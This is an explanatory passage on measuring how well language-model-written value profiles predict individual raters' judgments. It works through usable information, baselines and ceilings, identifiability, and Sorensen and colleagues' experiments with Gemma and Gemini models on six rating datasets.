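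The same subtraction works for a single judgment. Suppose a decoder given no information about Rosa assigns a 50% chance that she will call the tracking app wrong, and her profile raises this to 80%. She did call it wrong, so the profile's gain is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 nats. In another case, the profile might lower the probability of her actual answer from 60% to 30%, a gain of −0.69 nats. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would have done better to ignore the input. Usable information is the average over all cases, so a profile can help overall and still make predictions worse on particular questions.

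### Estimating it with two decoders

Nobody can search a whole predictive family for its best rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore train one model with the input and another with a blank in its place, then compare their losses on unseen data. Sorensen and colleagues adapt this procedure to raters:

1. Divide the raters at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Divide each rater's judgments into demonstrations and held-out judgments, with at least two of each, and have the encoder write a profile from the demonstrations.
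3. Train one decoder to predict the training raters' held-out judgments from profile and instance.
4. Train another decoder, starting from the same language model, to predict those judgments from the instance alone.
5. Run both decoders on the test raters' held-out judgments and subtract the average loss of the decoder with profiles from that of the decoder without.

The procedure is repeated for five random divisions of the raters. For demonstrations or demographics, another decoder is trained with that information in place of the profile.

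Training the decoder that receives no profiles makes the comparison fairer. A language model that hasn't been trained on a dataset may not capture how people usually answer in it, so a profile could seem useful merely by showing what kind of answer to expect. After training, both decoders have learned the usual answers.

When a decoder is tested on new raters, it can't have memorised their answers, but it may have seen the same questions in training. In OpinionQA, one of the 2025 datasets, all raters answered the same 77 survey questions. A decoder can therefore learn that people whose profiles mention limited government tend to choose a particular answer to one of those questions. Predicting a new rater's answers correctly then doesn't show that her profile would help predict her answer to a question nobody in the study had answered.

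The estimate also depends on how well training goes. Sorensen and colleagues call it unbiased, which is true for the loss of the decoders they trained but not for the loss of the best decoder in the family, which training may not find. The estimate is too low if the decoder with profiles falls further short of the best one, and too high if the decoder without profiles does.

Test results also have sampling error. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this error that typically halves when the number of samples quadruples and is looser for more flexible families of models. The bound assumes independent samples, but ratings by the same person aren't independent. A thousand ratings from ten people therefore provide less information about how people vary than a thousand ratings from five hundred people.

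### How much of the information a profile keeps

Dividing the usable information in a profile by that in the demonstrations behind it gives the share of *information preserved*. Here is an invented example, in nats:

| What the decoder reads besides the instance | Log loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | – |
| Demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Value profile | 0.86 | 0.14 |

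The profile preserves 70% of the reduction in loss that the demonstrations give (0.14 of 0.20). A loss of 1.00 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the person's actual answers is 37%. The profile raises this to 42% and the demonstrations to 45%.

If the losses were instead 1.000, 0.980 and 0.986, the profile would again preserve 70% of the gain from demonstrations, but it would raise the typical probability only from 36.8% to 37.3%. The share is also harder to measure when the gain is small. If the profile's loss is off by 0.01 in either direction, the share in the table could be anywhere from 65% to 75%, while in this smaller example it could be anywhere from 20% to 120%. Sorensen and colleagues report that profiles preserve over 70% on their four large datasets, but the size of the gain from demonstrations matters as much as that percentage.

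The profile's 0.14 need not be part of the demonstrations' 0.20, although the word "preserved" also implies that it is. The decoder may get information from the profile that it failed to find in the demonstrations. To check, researchers can give it both and see whether the loss falls below 0.80. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a quantity for such comparisons, the information in one variable that a model can use beyond what another already provides.

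### Why a summary can be easier to use than its source

If the encoder's only information about Rosa is her five answers, anything its three lines reveal about her must come from those answers. The data processing inequality, a theorem about Shannon information, implies that a profile written from demonstrations can't contain more of that information about her other judgments than the demonstrations do. This limit doesn't apply to a profile that Rosa writes herself, because she can draw on everything she knows about her own views.

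Shannon information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same Shannon information as the plain text because a powerful enough reader could decrypt it. A language model can use only the plain text, so decrypting the message makes prediction easier even though it adds no Shannon information.

An encoder can help a weaker decoder in the same way. With only Rosa's raw answers, the decoder would have to infer what reading a son's messages and hiding a father's diagnosis have in common. The profile already contains that connection. In the 2025 experiments, the best encoder was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, and the decoder was a much smaller model with 9 billion parameters, so the share preserved could in principle exceed 100%.

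Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes this on the grounds that processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality holds for Shannon information and usable information does not have to obey it.

Whether summaries help depends on the model and the data. Peng and colleagues used digital twins, language models that answer as a particular person after reading a large record of that person's past answers. Summaries about a tenth as long as the full records worked about as well. But in *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins from a German household survey, and raw answers worked better than a narrative summary for all three of their models when the models received everything available.

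### Floors and ceilings

An accuracy of 60% may be excellent or worthless, depending on how well a model could do without knowing the person and how consistent the person is. The *floor* is the score a method can reach without individual information. Random guessing is too weak a floor, and scoring that gives partial credit for near misses makes even random guesses look good. They scored 0.629 on the measure that Peng and colleagues used. Better floors are the population's usual answer, a prediction from demographics, and a trained model given no information about the person.

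Researchers often leave out simple baselines. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none reported how well the average answer would have predicted everyone's answers. When Ahn and colleagues made that comparison on four public datasets, the average answer beat the language model on all four. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that a ranking of language models can hide such a failure, because every model in it might do worse than a simple statistical method.

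Predictions can also be close to people's answers without telling the people apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time, as is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions puts the two people in the right order. The correlation between predictions and answers across people, calculated separately for each question, detects this difference.

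Another check is to reassign each person's predictions to someone else and score them again. Ahn and colleagues did this with one dataset, after subtracting the average answer to each question. The original predictions explained 4.44% of the remaining variation, while none of 10,000 random reassignments explained more than 0.04%. The predictions therefore contained some information about individuals, but not much.

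For the *ceiling*, researchers usually ask people the same questions again and count how often the answers match. If Rosa repeats only 80% of her answers, it seems unfair to expect a model to predict them all. *Normalised accuracy* adjusts for this:

normalised accuracy = share of answers predicted correctly ÷ share of answers the person repeats

If the decoder predicts 60% of Rosa's answers, its normalised accuracy is 60/80, or 75%. (Ahn and colleagues use the same name for accuracy with credit for near misses.)

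Dividing a score by the ceiling does not remove the floor. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a model various facts about 1,052 Americans and had it predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers two weeks later. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's average accuracies. The final column divides the distance from floor to score by the distance from floor to ceiling, using the most common answer as the floor.

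| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Here, a normalised accuracy of 75% can be reached without any information about the individual. Another well-known set of twins, built from the Twin-2K-500 survey, reached 71.7% accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives this as about 87.7% of the retest benchmark. Twin-2K-500 is one of the four datasets on which Ahn and colleagues found that the average answer did better than the language model.

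Test-retest consistency is also not a strict ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that whenever someone asks Rosa about reporting an unlicensed landlord, she has an 80% chance of saying "wrong" and a 20% chance of saying "acceptable", regardless of what she said before. Two of her answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always predicts "wrong" is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 118%. Her first answer is sometimes not her usual one, so a model that knows her usual answer can predict her second answer better than her first answer does. But no model can achieve an expected log loss below 0.50 on this question, because the randomness in her answers alone produces that much loss.

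Ahn and colleagues calculate a ceiling that avoids this problem. They use answers that the Twin-2K-500 participants gave about four weeks apart to estimate that 61.2% of the variation in how people differ from the average answer is stable. The rest is noise, which no model can predict.

The ceiling also varies by question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compared 68 questions from the same survey and found that questions people answered less consistently also tended to be harder for the language model, with a rank correlation of 0.64. A profile tested mainly on such questions will look worse than it is.

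### When different values fit the same ratings

Rosa's profile could beat every floor, come close to the ceiling and still list the wrong value, such as autonomy when she minds secrecy. The same problem arises with real data. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes systems that write a list of principles to explain a set of choices. Different procedures can produce lists that reconstruct the choices equally well but differ substantially in content.

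Collecting more of the same data may not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this by considering two possible worlds in which a person leaves exactly the same record but prefers different actions. Any method that sees only the record must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. If it chooses the right action for one world with probability *q*, it chooses the right action for the other with probability at most 1 − *q*. These probabilities can't both exceed a half, so in at least one world the method is wrong at least half the time, however long the record gets.

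But the proof requires identical records, and researchers can add cases where the two explanations predict different judgments, such as the daughter who openly takes over her father's money. Suppose the decoder gives an 80% chance that Rosa will call this wrong given the autonomy profile, and a 30% chance given the secrecy profile. If she does call it wrong, the autonomy profile has the lower loss by 0.98 nats.

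An average over many cases could easily hide this difference. If only one case in a hundred separates the two profiles, the false one's average loss is about 0.01 higher. Researchers should report such cases separately. It also helps to write a profile from one kind of case, such as conflicts at work, and test it on another, such as family disputes.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports on a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately. But when the researchers tested how it extrapolated from small amounts of data to the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. They could detect this because physicists already know the right law. Nobody can check Rosa's profile this way, because there is no verified list of her values.

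New cases may not settle the matter if people sometimes choose against their own preferences. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) discusses economic models of imperfectly rational choosers. For several of them, more than one version can explain the data even when the analyst has seen choices from every possible set of options. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Some economists suggest using evidence other than choices. For Rosa, this could mean asking her why she objected to the tracking app, although her explanation could also be mistaken.

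Held-out tests can still rule out many descriptions, even if they can't single one out. A profile describing Rosa as having no interest in honesty would poorly predict her five answers and many others. When several profiles remain, it is more accurate to report what they have in common, that Rosa objects to secret intrusions, than to choose one explanation for her objection.

### Words that predict for other reasons

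A profile can also predict well without accurately describing a person's values. Some people rarely choose "wrong" in any survey, and an encoder may describe this habit as tolerance. The decoder will then correctly predict lenient ratings whether or not the person is tolerant.

There is some evidence that such habits account for only a small part of how people differ. Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variation that Ahn and colleagues found in Twin-2K-500, only 6.4 came from a tendency to answer higher or lower than other people across all questions. The other 54.8 were specific to particular questions. But that survey covers many topics, and habits may matter more when people rate hundreds of comments on a single toxicity scale. A general tendency can also reflect a real attitude, since somebody who rates every comment as harmless may believe in free expression.

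Demographic hints are harder to dismiss. A profile that mentions "traditional religious morality" may lead the decoder to guess the rater's age and politics and predict from those. Peng and colleagues compared twins given a person's full record, including over 500 past answers, with twins given only 14 demographic facts. The two groups behaved much alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-record twins' answers differed by 0.132 on average from the demographic twins' answers and by 0.252 from the real people's.

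Researchers can test for this by giving demographics to both decoders and measuring what the profile adds. In the invented example, suppose the loss is 0.90 with demographics alone and 0.84 with the profile added. The profile then lowers the loss by 0.06 nats beyond demographics, compared with 0.14 on its own. Researchers can test for response habits the same way, by giving both decoders the rater's average rating. This method may be too strict, though. If Rosa values honesty because of her religion, subtracting what her religion predicts also subtracts part of a true description of her.

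Some texts predict a person's answer because they contain it or a fact that implies it. Park and colleagues found that their interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, which doesn't depend on the student's values. Phrasing seemed to matter less, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7% when they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries that removed people's own wording.

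Changing the profile can help separate these explanations. If a paraphrase with the same meaning makes predictions much worse, the decoder was probably relying on particular words. If deleting the line about privacy raises the loss on privacy cases but not on others, the line was affecting predictions in the way its meaning suggests. The decoder needs this check because training may have taught it to associate certain phrases with harsh ratings, whatever the phrases mean. Sorensen and colleagues left their encoder untrained, partly to keep its profiles understandable to people.

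These edits test how the decoder uses the profile, not whether the profile fits Rosa. Comparing the changed predictions with her actual answers also provides evidence about her, but that evidence depends on how the decoder interprets the text. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* notes that different language models can interpret the same principles differently, so repeating the test with another decoder is worthwhile.

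### Values that people reject

Rosa might read in her profile that she puts honesty ahead of people's feelings and say this isn't true of her, even though the line predicts her answers well. She may be wrong about what moves her. But the pattern in her answers might also reflect habit or a misunderstanding of the questions, and capturing either of these improves an encoder's score on a predictive test just as much as capturing a value does.

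Part of the disagreement is about what "value" means. If it means whatever reliably guides a person's choices, accurate prediction is good evidence, provided that researchers have dealt with the other explanations. If it means a principle the person would endorse on reflection, her own verdict is direct evidence, though less so when it is hasty. Researchers should make clear which of these a profile is meant to describe. For example, "usually approves of blunt honesty" is a safer reading of Rosa's answers than "believes that honesty matters more than kindness".

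Researchers could ask Rosa to correct the line, then have the decoder predict her judgments on new cases from each version. If the original predicts better, she may have a tendency that she doesn't recognise or doesn't like. If her correction predicts better, the encoder probably misread her. Prediction accuracy can't show whether her profile should describe the tendency or the principle she would rather follow, which matters a great deal if a system will act on her behalf.

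## Experiments on predicting raters from a written profile

Sorensen and colleagues tested written profiles on six existing datasets, in more than 650 training runs. They collected no new judgments and did not show anyone their own profile, so the experiments test how well profiles predict judgments, but not whether people recognise themselves in them.

### From judgments to a profile

The researchers split each rater's judgments into a fitting set, from which the encoder wrote the profile, and a held-out evaluation set. The size of the fitting set was random, from two judgments to two fewer than the rater's total, so the profile of someone with 40 judgments might be based on 3 of them or on 35.

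The encoders were three Google models: Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 27 billion, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For every dataset, they received the same short instruction to "output a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater may have". The prompt doesn't mention prediction or other raters, so the encoder has no instruction to focus on how this rater differs from others.

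One profile that Gemini wrote for a rater of online comments has seven entries, including "Tolerance for casual swearing and internet slang", "Emphasis on harmful intent" and "Cultural or generational influences". The first two would help a decoder guess how this person rates a rude joke, but the third is true of everybody.

The decoder is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned it, adjusting its parameters to give higher probability to the judgments that training raters made. They stopped after one pass through the data because further passes tend to worsen calibration. They also had to store part of the model at higher numerical precision, because Gemma 2 normally rounds its numbers too coarsely to give likely answers finely graded probabilities. They tested the decoder on the half of the raters who had not appeared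 in training, and repeated everything for five random splits.

Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder and left the encoder frozen, partly because a prompted encoder already worked well. They also wanted the method to carry over from one dataset to another and the profiles to be understandable to people. Training both models together could have produced a private code in which "values humour" meant, say, that the rater picks "toxic" one time in five. Such a profile might predict very well but mislead anyone who read it. Freezing the encoder prevents its wording from drifting this way, although the decoder can still learn to attach odd meanings to ordinary words. It also means that the encoder doesn't learn which details help prediction. Sorensen and colleagues leave training it to future work.

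### The six datasets

The last column is the number of ratings divided by the number of raters.

| Dataset | What raters judge | Options | Raters | Ratings | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Survey questions about American society and politics | 2–6 | 10,000 | 731,000 | 73 |
| Kumar hate speech | Whether an online comment is toxic | 2 | 864 | 37,000 | 43 |
| DICES | Whether a conversation is toxic | 3 | 160 | 65,000 | 406 |
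| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 3 | 4,500 | 199,000 | 44 |
| Habermas | Agreement with statements about British politics | 7 | 259 | 3,100 | 12 |
| PRISM | Which of two chatbot replies is better | 2 | 1,400 | 8,000 | 6 |

Five of the six datasets contain people's choices from fixed options on questions where they can reasonably disagree. ValuePrism instead uses GPT-4's labels and treats values, rights and duties as the raters. All six identify which judgments came from the same rater. To simplify the data, the researchers reduced the hate-speech ratings to two options and used one randomly chosen wave of the OpinionQA survey. For PRISM, they paired the reply each person chose with the one that person rated next highest, which makes the task hard because these are the closest comparisons.

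Habermas and PRISM are too small to give firm results. Half the raters go into training, and on average half of their judgments go to the encoder, so the Habermas decoder learns from fewer than 800 judgments, compared with more than 180,000 for OpinionQA. The test sets are just as small. Training could also be unstable, as one PRISM result shows. When the researchers gave the decoder information about whether each person used language models indirectly, its log loss rose from 0.684 to 0.833, with a margin of error of 0.145. The decoder could have ignored that information, so training probably went wrong in at least one of the five runs. Sorensen and colleagues report both datasets but draw their conclusions mainly from the other four, and this section does the same.

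### What predicted best

The table gives log loss on held-out judgments, with accuracy in brackets. Gemini wrote the profiles. The last column uses the most demonstrations the researchers tried, which was 32 for OpinionQA, the hate-speech data and ValuePrism, 16 for DICES, and 8 for Habermas and PRISM.

| Dataset | No information | Demographics | Profile | Profile and demographics | Demonstrations |
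|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.987 (52.0%) | 0.859 (61.0%) | 0.870 (60.3%) | 0.829 (62.4%) | 0.829 (62.3%) |
| Kumar hate speech | 0.569 (70.5%) | 0.565 (70.7%) | 0.509 (74.8%) | 0.509 (75.0%) | 0.489 (76.3%) |
| DICES | 0.668 (71.8%) | 0.667 (71.6%) | 0.594 (75.7%) | 0.598 (75.4%) | 0.563 (77.0%) |
| ValuePrism | 0.852 (59.2%) | – | 0.566 (77.3%) | – | 0.547 (77.9%) |
| Habermas | 1.838 (24.8%) | 1.822 (25.3%) | 1.817 (25.8%) | 1.785 (27.2%) | 1.797 (27.9%) |
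| PRISM | 0.684 (56.6%) | 0.679 (58.6%) | 0.665 (60.4%) | 0.668 (60.8%) | 0.676 (58.0%) |

On the four large datasets, demonstrations predict better than profiles, and profiles predict better than demographics on all but OpinionQA. Both demonstrations and Gemini's profiles improve significantly on a trained decoder given no information about the rater.

The improvement is modest in absolute terms. With a profile, the decoder gets about 8 more judgments right in every hundred on OpinionQA, and about 4 more on both the hate-speech data and DICES. The gain on ValuePrism is 18, but its raters aren't people, as explained below. The profile removes 10% to 12% of the log loss that remains after the decoder has read the question, while demonstrations remove 14% to 16%.

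Some of the loss that remains with the profile must come from information about the rater that the profile left out or that the decoder couldn't get from it, because demonstrations reduce the loss further on all four large datasets. Sorensen and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest calling all of the remaining loss *aleatoric*, meaning random variation that no further knowledge could reduce. How much of the rest is random is unknown, because the comparison includes no test-retest figures for these raters. An accuracy of 75% on DICES could be close to the best possible or well short of it.

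On PRISM, profiles appear to work better than demonstrations, the reverse of the usual order, but this could be noise. The two losses differ by 0.011, and each has a margin of error of 0.006 or more. Even the lower loss is only slightly below 0.693, the loss from giving each reply a 50% chance. If the effect is real, it could be because a typical PRISM rater has only about six judgments, so the decoder gets at most four demonstrations. Each demonstration also contains two chatbot replies, and a short list of preferences may be easier for a small model to use.

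### The 70% result

Gemini's profiles preserve 74% of the usable information in the demonstrations on OpinionQA, 76% on the hate-speech data, 71% on DICES and 94% on ValuePrism. (On PRISM the figure comes to 220%, but only because demonstrations gained just 0.009 nats there.)

It may be easier to judge a profile by how many of the rater's past answers it can replace. On OpinionQA, the decoder does exactly as well with a profile as with eight past answers. On the hate-speech data and DICES, it does better with a profile than with four answers but worse than with eight. The encoder usually inferred the profile from many more answers than that.

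The paper's main text describes the profile and the demonstrations as coming from the same judgments. According to its reproducibility statement, however, the encoder reads the whole fitting part, while the decoder gets only the first judgments in it, up to the limit being tested. This makes the 71% for DICES a problematic comparison, because the average rater's profile is based on about 200 judgments, while the decoder never receives more than 16 of them.

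More demonstrations would probably have helped. Going from 8 to 16 on DICES lowered the loss from 0.580 to 0.563, and going from 16 to 32 on OpinionQA lowered it from 0.843 to 0.829. If a decoder were given every fitting judgment and kept improving, the share preserved would fall below the published figure. The hate-speech result should be less affected, because raters there average 43 judgments, so a fitting part will often contain fewer than 32.

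The profiles are still useful because a decoder with limited room for text can't take in 200 conversations but can take in a profile based on all of them. The 70% is best read as a comparison with a moderate number of demonstrations, not with a rater's full record.

### What the smaller encoders wrote

Profiles from the two Gemma models were often much less useful. The figures below are usable information in nats, where zero means the profile made no difference.

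| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.069 | 0.120 | 0.117 |
| Kumar hate speech | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.060 |
| DICES | −0.015 | −0.038 | 0.074 |
| ValuePrism | 0.220 | 0.237 | 0.286 |

Profiles generally improve with the size of the encoder, as Sorensen and colleagues conclude, but the 27-billion-parameter model matches Gemini on OpinionQA and does worse than the smallest model on DICES. With the 27-billion-parameter model's profiles, the DICES decoder was right 69.9% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always given the most common answer.

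Usable information is never negative for the best possible decoder, but the estimate can be negative when the decoder learns from limited data. DICES has only 80 raters in each training half, with about 200 evaluation judgments per rater. The decoder probably learned links between certain phrases and strict or lenient ratings that held for those 80 people but not for the other 80.

The sample profiles in the paper's appendix suggest why Gemma's text was so easy to misuse. One DICES profile from the smaller model lists open-mindedness, respect, kindness, empathy and a dislike of hostility. One from the larger model consists entirely of "Respect for others", and another includes the belief that AI safety is important. Nearly every rater would accept these values, so they don't help to tell raters apart. In contrast, eight of Gemini's ten DICES samples open with how tolerant or lenient the rater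 is. A phrase like "High tolerance for rudeness and negativity" implies a prediction about the rater's judgments.

The profile may also do little more than restate how often the rater chose "toxic". An encoder that counts a rater's answers and writes "high tolerance" when few of them are "toxic" would help the decoder without identifying any value. Giving a decoder the rater's share of "toxic" answers would show whether the profile adds anything beyond that share. The 2025 comparison has no such condition, so its results on DICES and the hate-speech data can't separate a tolerant outlook from a habit of rarely picking one option.

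Length may explain part of the difference between encoders. Several of the Gemma samples break off mid-sentence, as if the model had reached a word limit, while Gemini's don't. One of Gemini's OpinionQA profiles has 27 entries, many of which paraphrase individual survey answers, such as the rater's view that rising gun ownership is very bad for society. The encoder never had the answers being tested, so this doesn't leak them. But such a profile is closer to a prose copy of the demonstrations than to a short statement of the rater's values, so its predictive success is little evidence that the encoder found the principles behind the answers.

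### Profiles and demographics

On OpinionQA, demographic facts predict a person's answers a little better than a profile does, and a few of those facts account for nearly all of the gain. Political ideology alone lowers the log loss from 0.987 to 0.896, and party alone lowers it to 0.918, whereas sex, education and income each lower it by only 0.002. The researchers also grouped the survey's items into "identity" and "value" columns. The identity items together gave 0.015 nats of usable information and the value items gave 0.106, out of 0.128 for all the items combined.

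Asking people in OpinionQA whether they are conservative is already asking about their values, and they answer for themselves instead of having a model guess. So OpinionQA doesn't really show that background predicts people's judgments better than values do.

The profiles seem to contain much of the same information as the demographics. Some of Gemini's samples simply describe the rater as conservative or progressive-leaning. An OpinionQA profile on its own lowers the decoder's loss by 0.117 nats, but adding it when the decoder already has the demographics lowers the loss by only 0.030. About three quarters of the profile's contribution therefore overlaps with the demographics.

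On the other two large datasets that include demographics, there is almost no overlap between the information in the profile and the demographics. On the hate-speech data, the profile lowers the loss by 0.060 nats on its own and by 0.056 when added to demographics. On DICES, the reductions are 0.074 and 0.069. This is good evidence against the worry that Gemini's profiles work by hinting at a person's age, race or politics, at least on these tasks and for the facts that the datasets record.

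Demographics may still have been at a disadvantage there. A decoder can infer from ordinary English that someone with a high tolerance for insults will call fewer comments toxic, but it must learn from the training raters how an age bracket or a level of education relates to ratings. There were about 5,000 training raters in OpinionQA, about 430 in the hate-speech data and 80 in DICES. One sign of trouble is that, on the hate-speech data, the importance of religion to the rater improved predictions by 0.010 nats when given alone, while all 18 facts together improved them by 0.003. A decoder that used the full list properly would have done at least as well with it as with religion alone.

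Sorensen and colleagues write that profiles and demographics together generally make the best representation. Among the options that don't use demonstrations, the combination comes first or close to first on every dataset that has demographics, but it clearly beats a profile alone only on OpinionQA and Habermas. On the hate-speech data and DICES, adding demographics to a profile makes no real difference, and demonstrations still perform much better.

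### Raters that are values, not people

The strongest result in the comparison comes from ValuePrism, which contains no individual people's judgments. The researchers instead treated each value, right or duty in the dataset as a "rater". For example, honesty's judgment of an action is moral if GPT-4 had marked honesty as supporting the action, immoral if it had marked honesty as opposing it, and dependent on context if it had marked honesty as able to do either. The researchers kept only items with at least four such judgments, about 4,500 in total.

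A rater of this kind is much easier to describe than Rosa. It has one concern, and it doesn't get tired, make exceptions for family, or balance honesty against kindness. A language model also produced all of its judgments, which may be easier for another language model to summarise than a person's. The 94% preserved on ValuePrism should therefore not count as evidence about people. Without that figure, the range for the large datasets is 71% to 76%.

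ValuePrism does have an advantage that the other datasets lack, because the correct description of each rater is known. The researchers could give the decoder the original value, right or duty in place of an inferred profile:

| What the decoder reads besides the situation | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.852 | 59.2% |
| Inferred profile | 0.566 | 77.3% |
| 32 demonstrations | 0.547 | 77.9% |
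| The original value, right or duty | 0.493 | 80.1% |
| The original and the inferred profile | 0.491 | 80.3% |

The correct description of a rater predicts their judgments better than 32 demonstrations do, even though it may be just a word or two. Demonstrations predict best in the other large datasets partly because nobody has a correct description of those raters.

The inferred profile provides 80% as much usable information as the original, and adding it to the original hardly helps. We would expect this if the encoder had recovered most of the right value and little else of use. But a profile can also predict well by naming a neighbouring value, so the result doesn't prove it. The researchers could have counted how often the profile named the original value, but they don't report this.

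One of Gemini's printed profiles shows why the number of entries would matter. The rater had only two fitting judgments, both approving of actions that help homeless people. Gemini turned them into twelve entries, including compassion, a right to housing, utilitarianism, a possible religious belief in charity, and optimism about social change. Only one value, right or duty was behind the two judgments. One or more entries may describe it, but most must be wrong or irrelevant. A decoder can still use such a list if the useful entry is on it, but a person reading this kind of profile of herself would have more to object to.

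### New people, familiar questions

The other main limit is that Sorensen and colleagues kept the test raters out of training but not the questions. They state that in OpinionQA and DICES all raters judged the same items. This is nearly exact for OpinionQA, where each person answered about 73 of the 77 questions on average. For DICES, the published totals imply that the average rater judged about 41% of the 990 conversations. But each conversation still has about 66 ratings, so the decoder had almost certainly seen every conversation in training.

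The OpinionQA decoder was trained on more than 2,000 answers to each question, so its 60.3% accuracy shows only that a profile helps predict how a new person will answer a question the decoder was trained on. If Rosa used the system for advice on a problem of her own, she would be asking a question it was not trained on.

The hate-speech data come closer to that situation because they contain only about two ratings per comment, so many of the test comments were probably new to the decoder. The profile still raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.8%, a slightly larger gain than on DICES. Each PRISM item has only one rating, so every test item was new, but the gain there is too uncertain to add much evidence. The hate-speech dataset therefore offers the best evidence among the large datasets that profiles can help with new people and new items together. A cleaner test would withhold both a set of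 raters and a set of items from training.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested decoders on datasets that the decoders had not been trained on. For each of the six datasets, they averaged the parameters of the decoders trained on the other five. The averaged decoder's log loss was equal to or lower than the untrained Gemma model's on every dataset, so some of what decoders learn about using profiles transfers to new datasets. Training on the dataset itself still gave the best results, so a good decoder for a new task needs other people's judgments on that task.

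It is also unclear whether the method extends beyond fixed options. Habermas is the only one of the six datasets in which people also explained their answers in a few sentences, and the researchers trained a decoder to predict those explanations. Demonstrations improved its predictions, but profiles and demographics did not. Some raters start every explanation with the same phrase, so the demonstrations may have helped only with style. The dataset also has few ratings, so the decoder may not have had enough training to use the profiles.

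### Models from 2024

Sorensen and colleagues tested only two model families, Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, partly because of their hardware and the cost of the runs. They see no reason to think the results depend on these models. They presented the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, with the same main result of 70%. There appears to be no published rerun of the comparison with newer models.

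Sorensen, the paper's first author, has since moved to methods that don't rely on written values. His *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) repeats the 70% result, then introduces Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on more than 40 datasets to infer from examples what kind of answer to give. He builds a system called OptICL on Spectrum Tuning and reports that it predicts individuals' subjective judgments better than earlier systems.

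Newer models could raise or lower the 70%. A stronger encoder should write more informative profiles, as Gemini did compared with Gemma on most of the datasets. But a stronger decoder might also get more out of raw demonstrations, which would lower the share that a profile preserves even if predictions from the profile improved. The latest chatbot also won't necessarily be a better decoder. Sorensen finds that current methods of training models to follow instructions make them worse at adapting to subjective judgments.

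## Experiments that swap, group or pool profiles

A low log loss shows that a profile helps the decoder predict a rater's judgments, but not that the decoder interprets the words as a reader would. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues kept the situation fixed, swapped the profile and looked at how the prediction changed, using the decoders and Gemini-written profiles from their rating experiments. They also used profiles to sort raters into groups and to simulate a population.

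### Matching predictions to profiles

The swapping test has three steps:

1. Run the decoder on one instance with 100 different profiles.
2. Pick the two profiles whose predictions differ most.
3. Show a judge the instance, the two profiles and the two predictions, and ask which profile goes with which prediction.

To measure how far two predictions *P* and *Q* differ, the researchers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

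JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the extra log loss from predicting with *M* when the answers follow *P*. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and reaches 1 bit when no answer is possible under both.

One ValuePrism instance is choosing not to get a vaccine. One profile puts the collective good above individual needs, and the other describes a strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy. The decoder's two predictions were:

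| Prediction | Moral | Depends on context | Immoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 92% | 7% | 2% |
| Y | 3% | 3% | 94% |

Their divergence is about 0.79 bits. Prediction X belongs to the liberty profile, as most readers would guess.

The judge matched 96.3% of pairs correctly on the hate-speech data, 95.5% on DICES, 94.8% on OpinionQA, 91.7% on ValuePrism, 89.8% on Habermas and 80.0% on PRISM, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence that the decoder hasn't turned the profiles into a private code. If it had, a judge relying only on ordinary English would have done little better than chance.

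But the test is easy because it uses the two most different profiles out of 100. Some of the matches are also close to tautologies. A judge doesn't need to understand a rater's values to connect "High tolerance for offensive language" with a low probability of "toxic". The ValuePrism result is more impressive because the judge had to infer a verdict on vaccines from a belief in liberty.

The test also swaps whole profiles, so a high score doesn't show that deleting a single line would change only the predictions it should. Sorensen and colleagues leave the related question of what decoders do when a profile contains conflicting values to future work.

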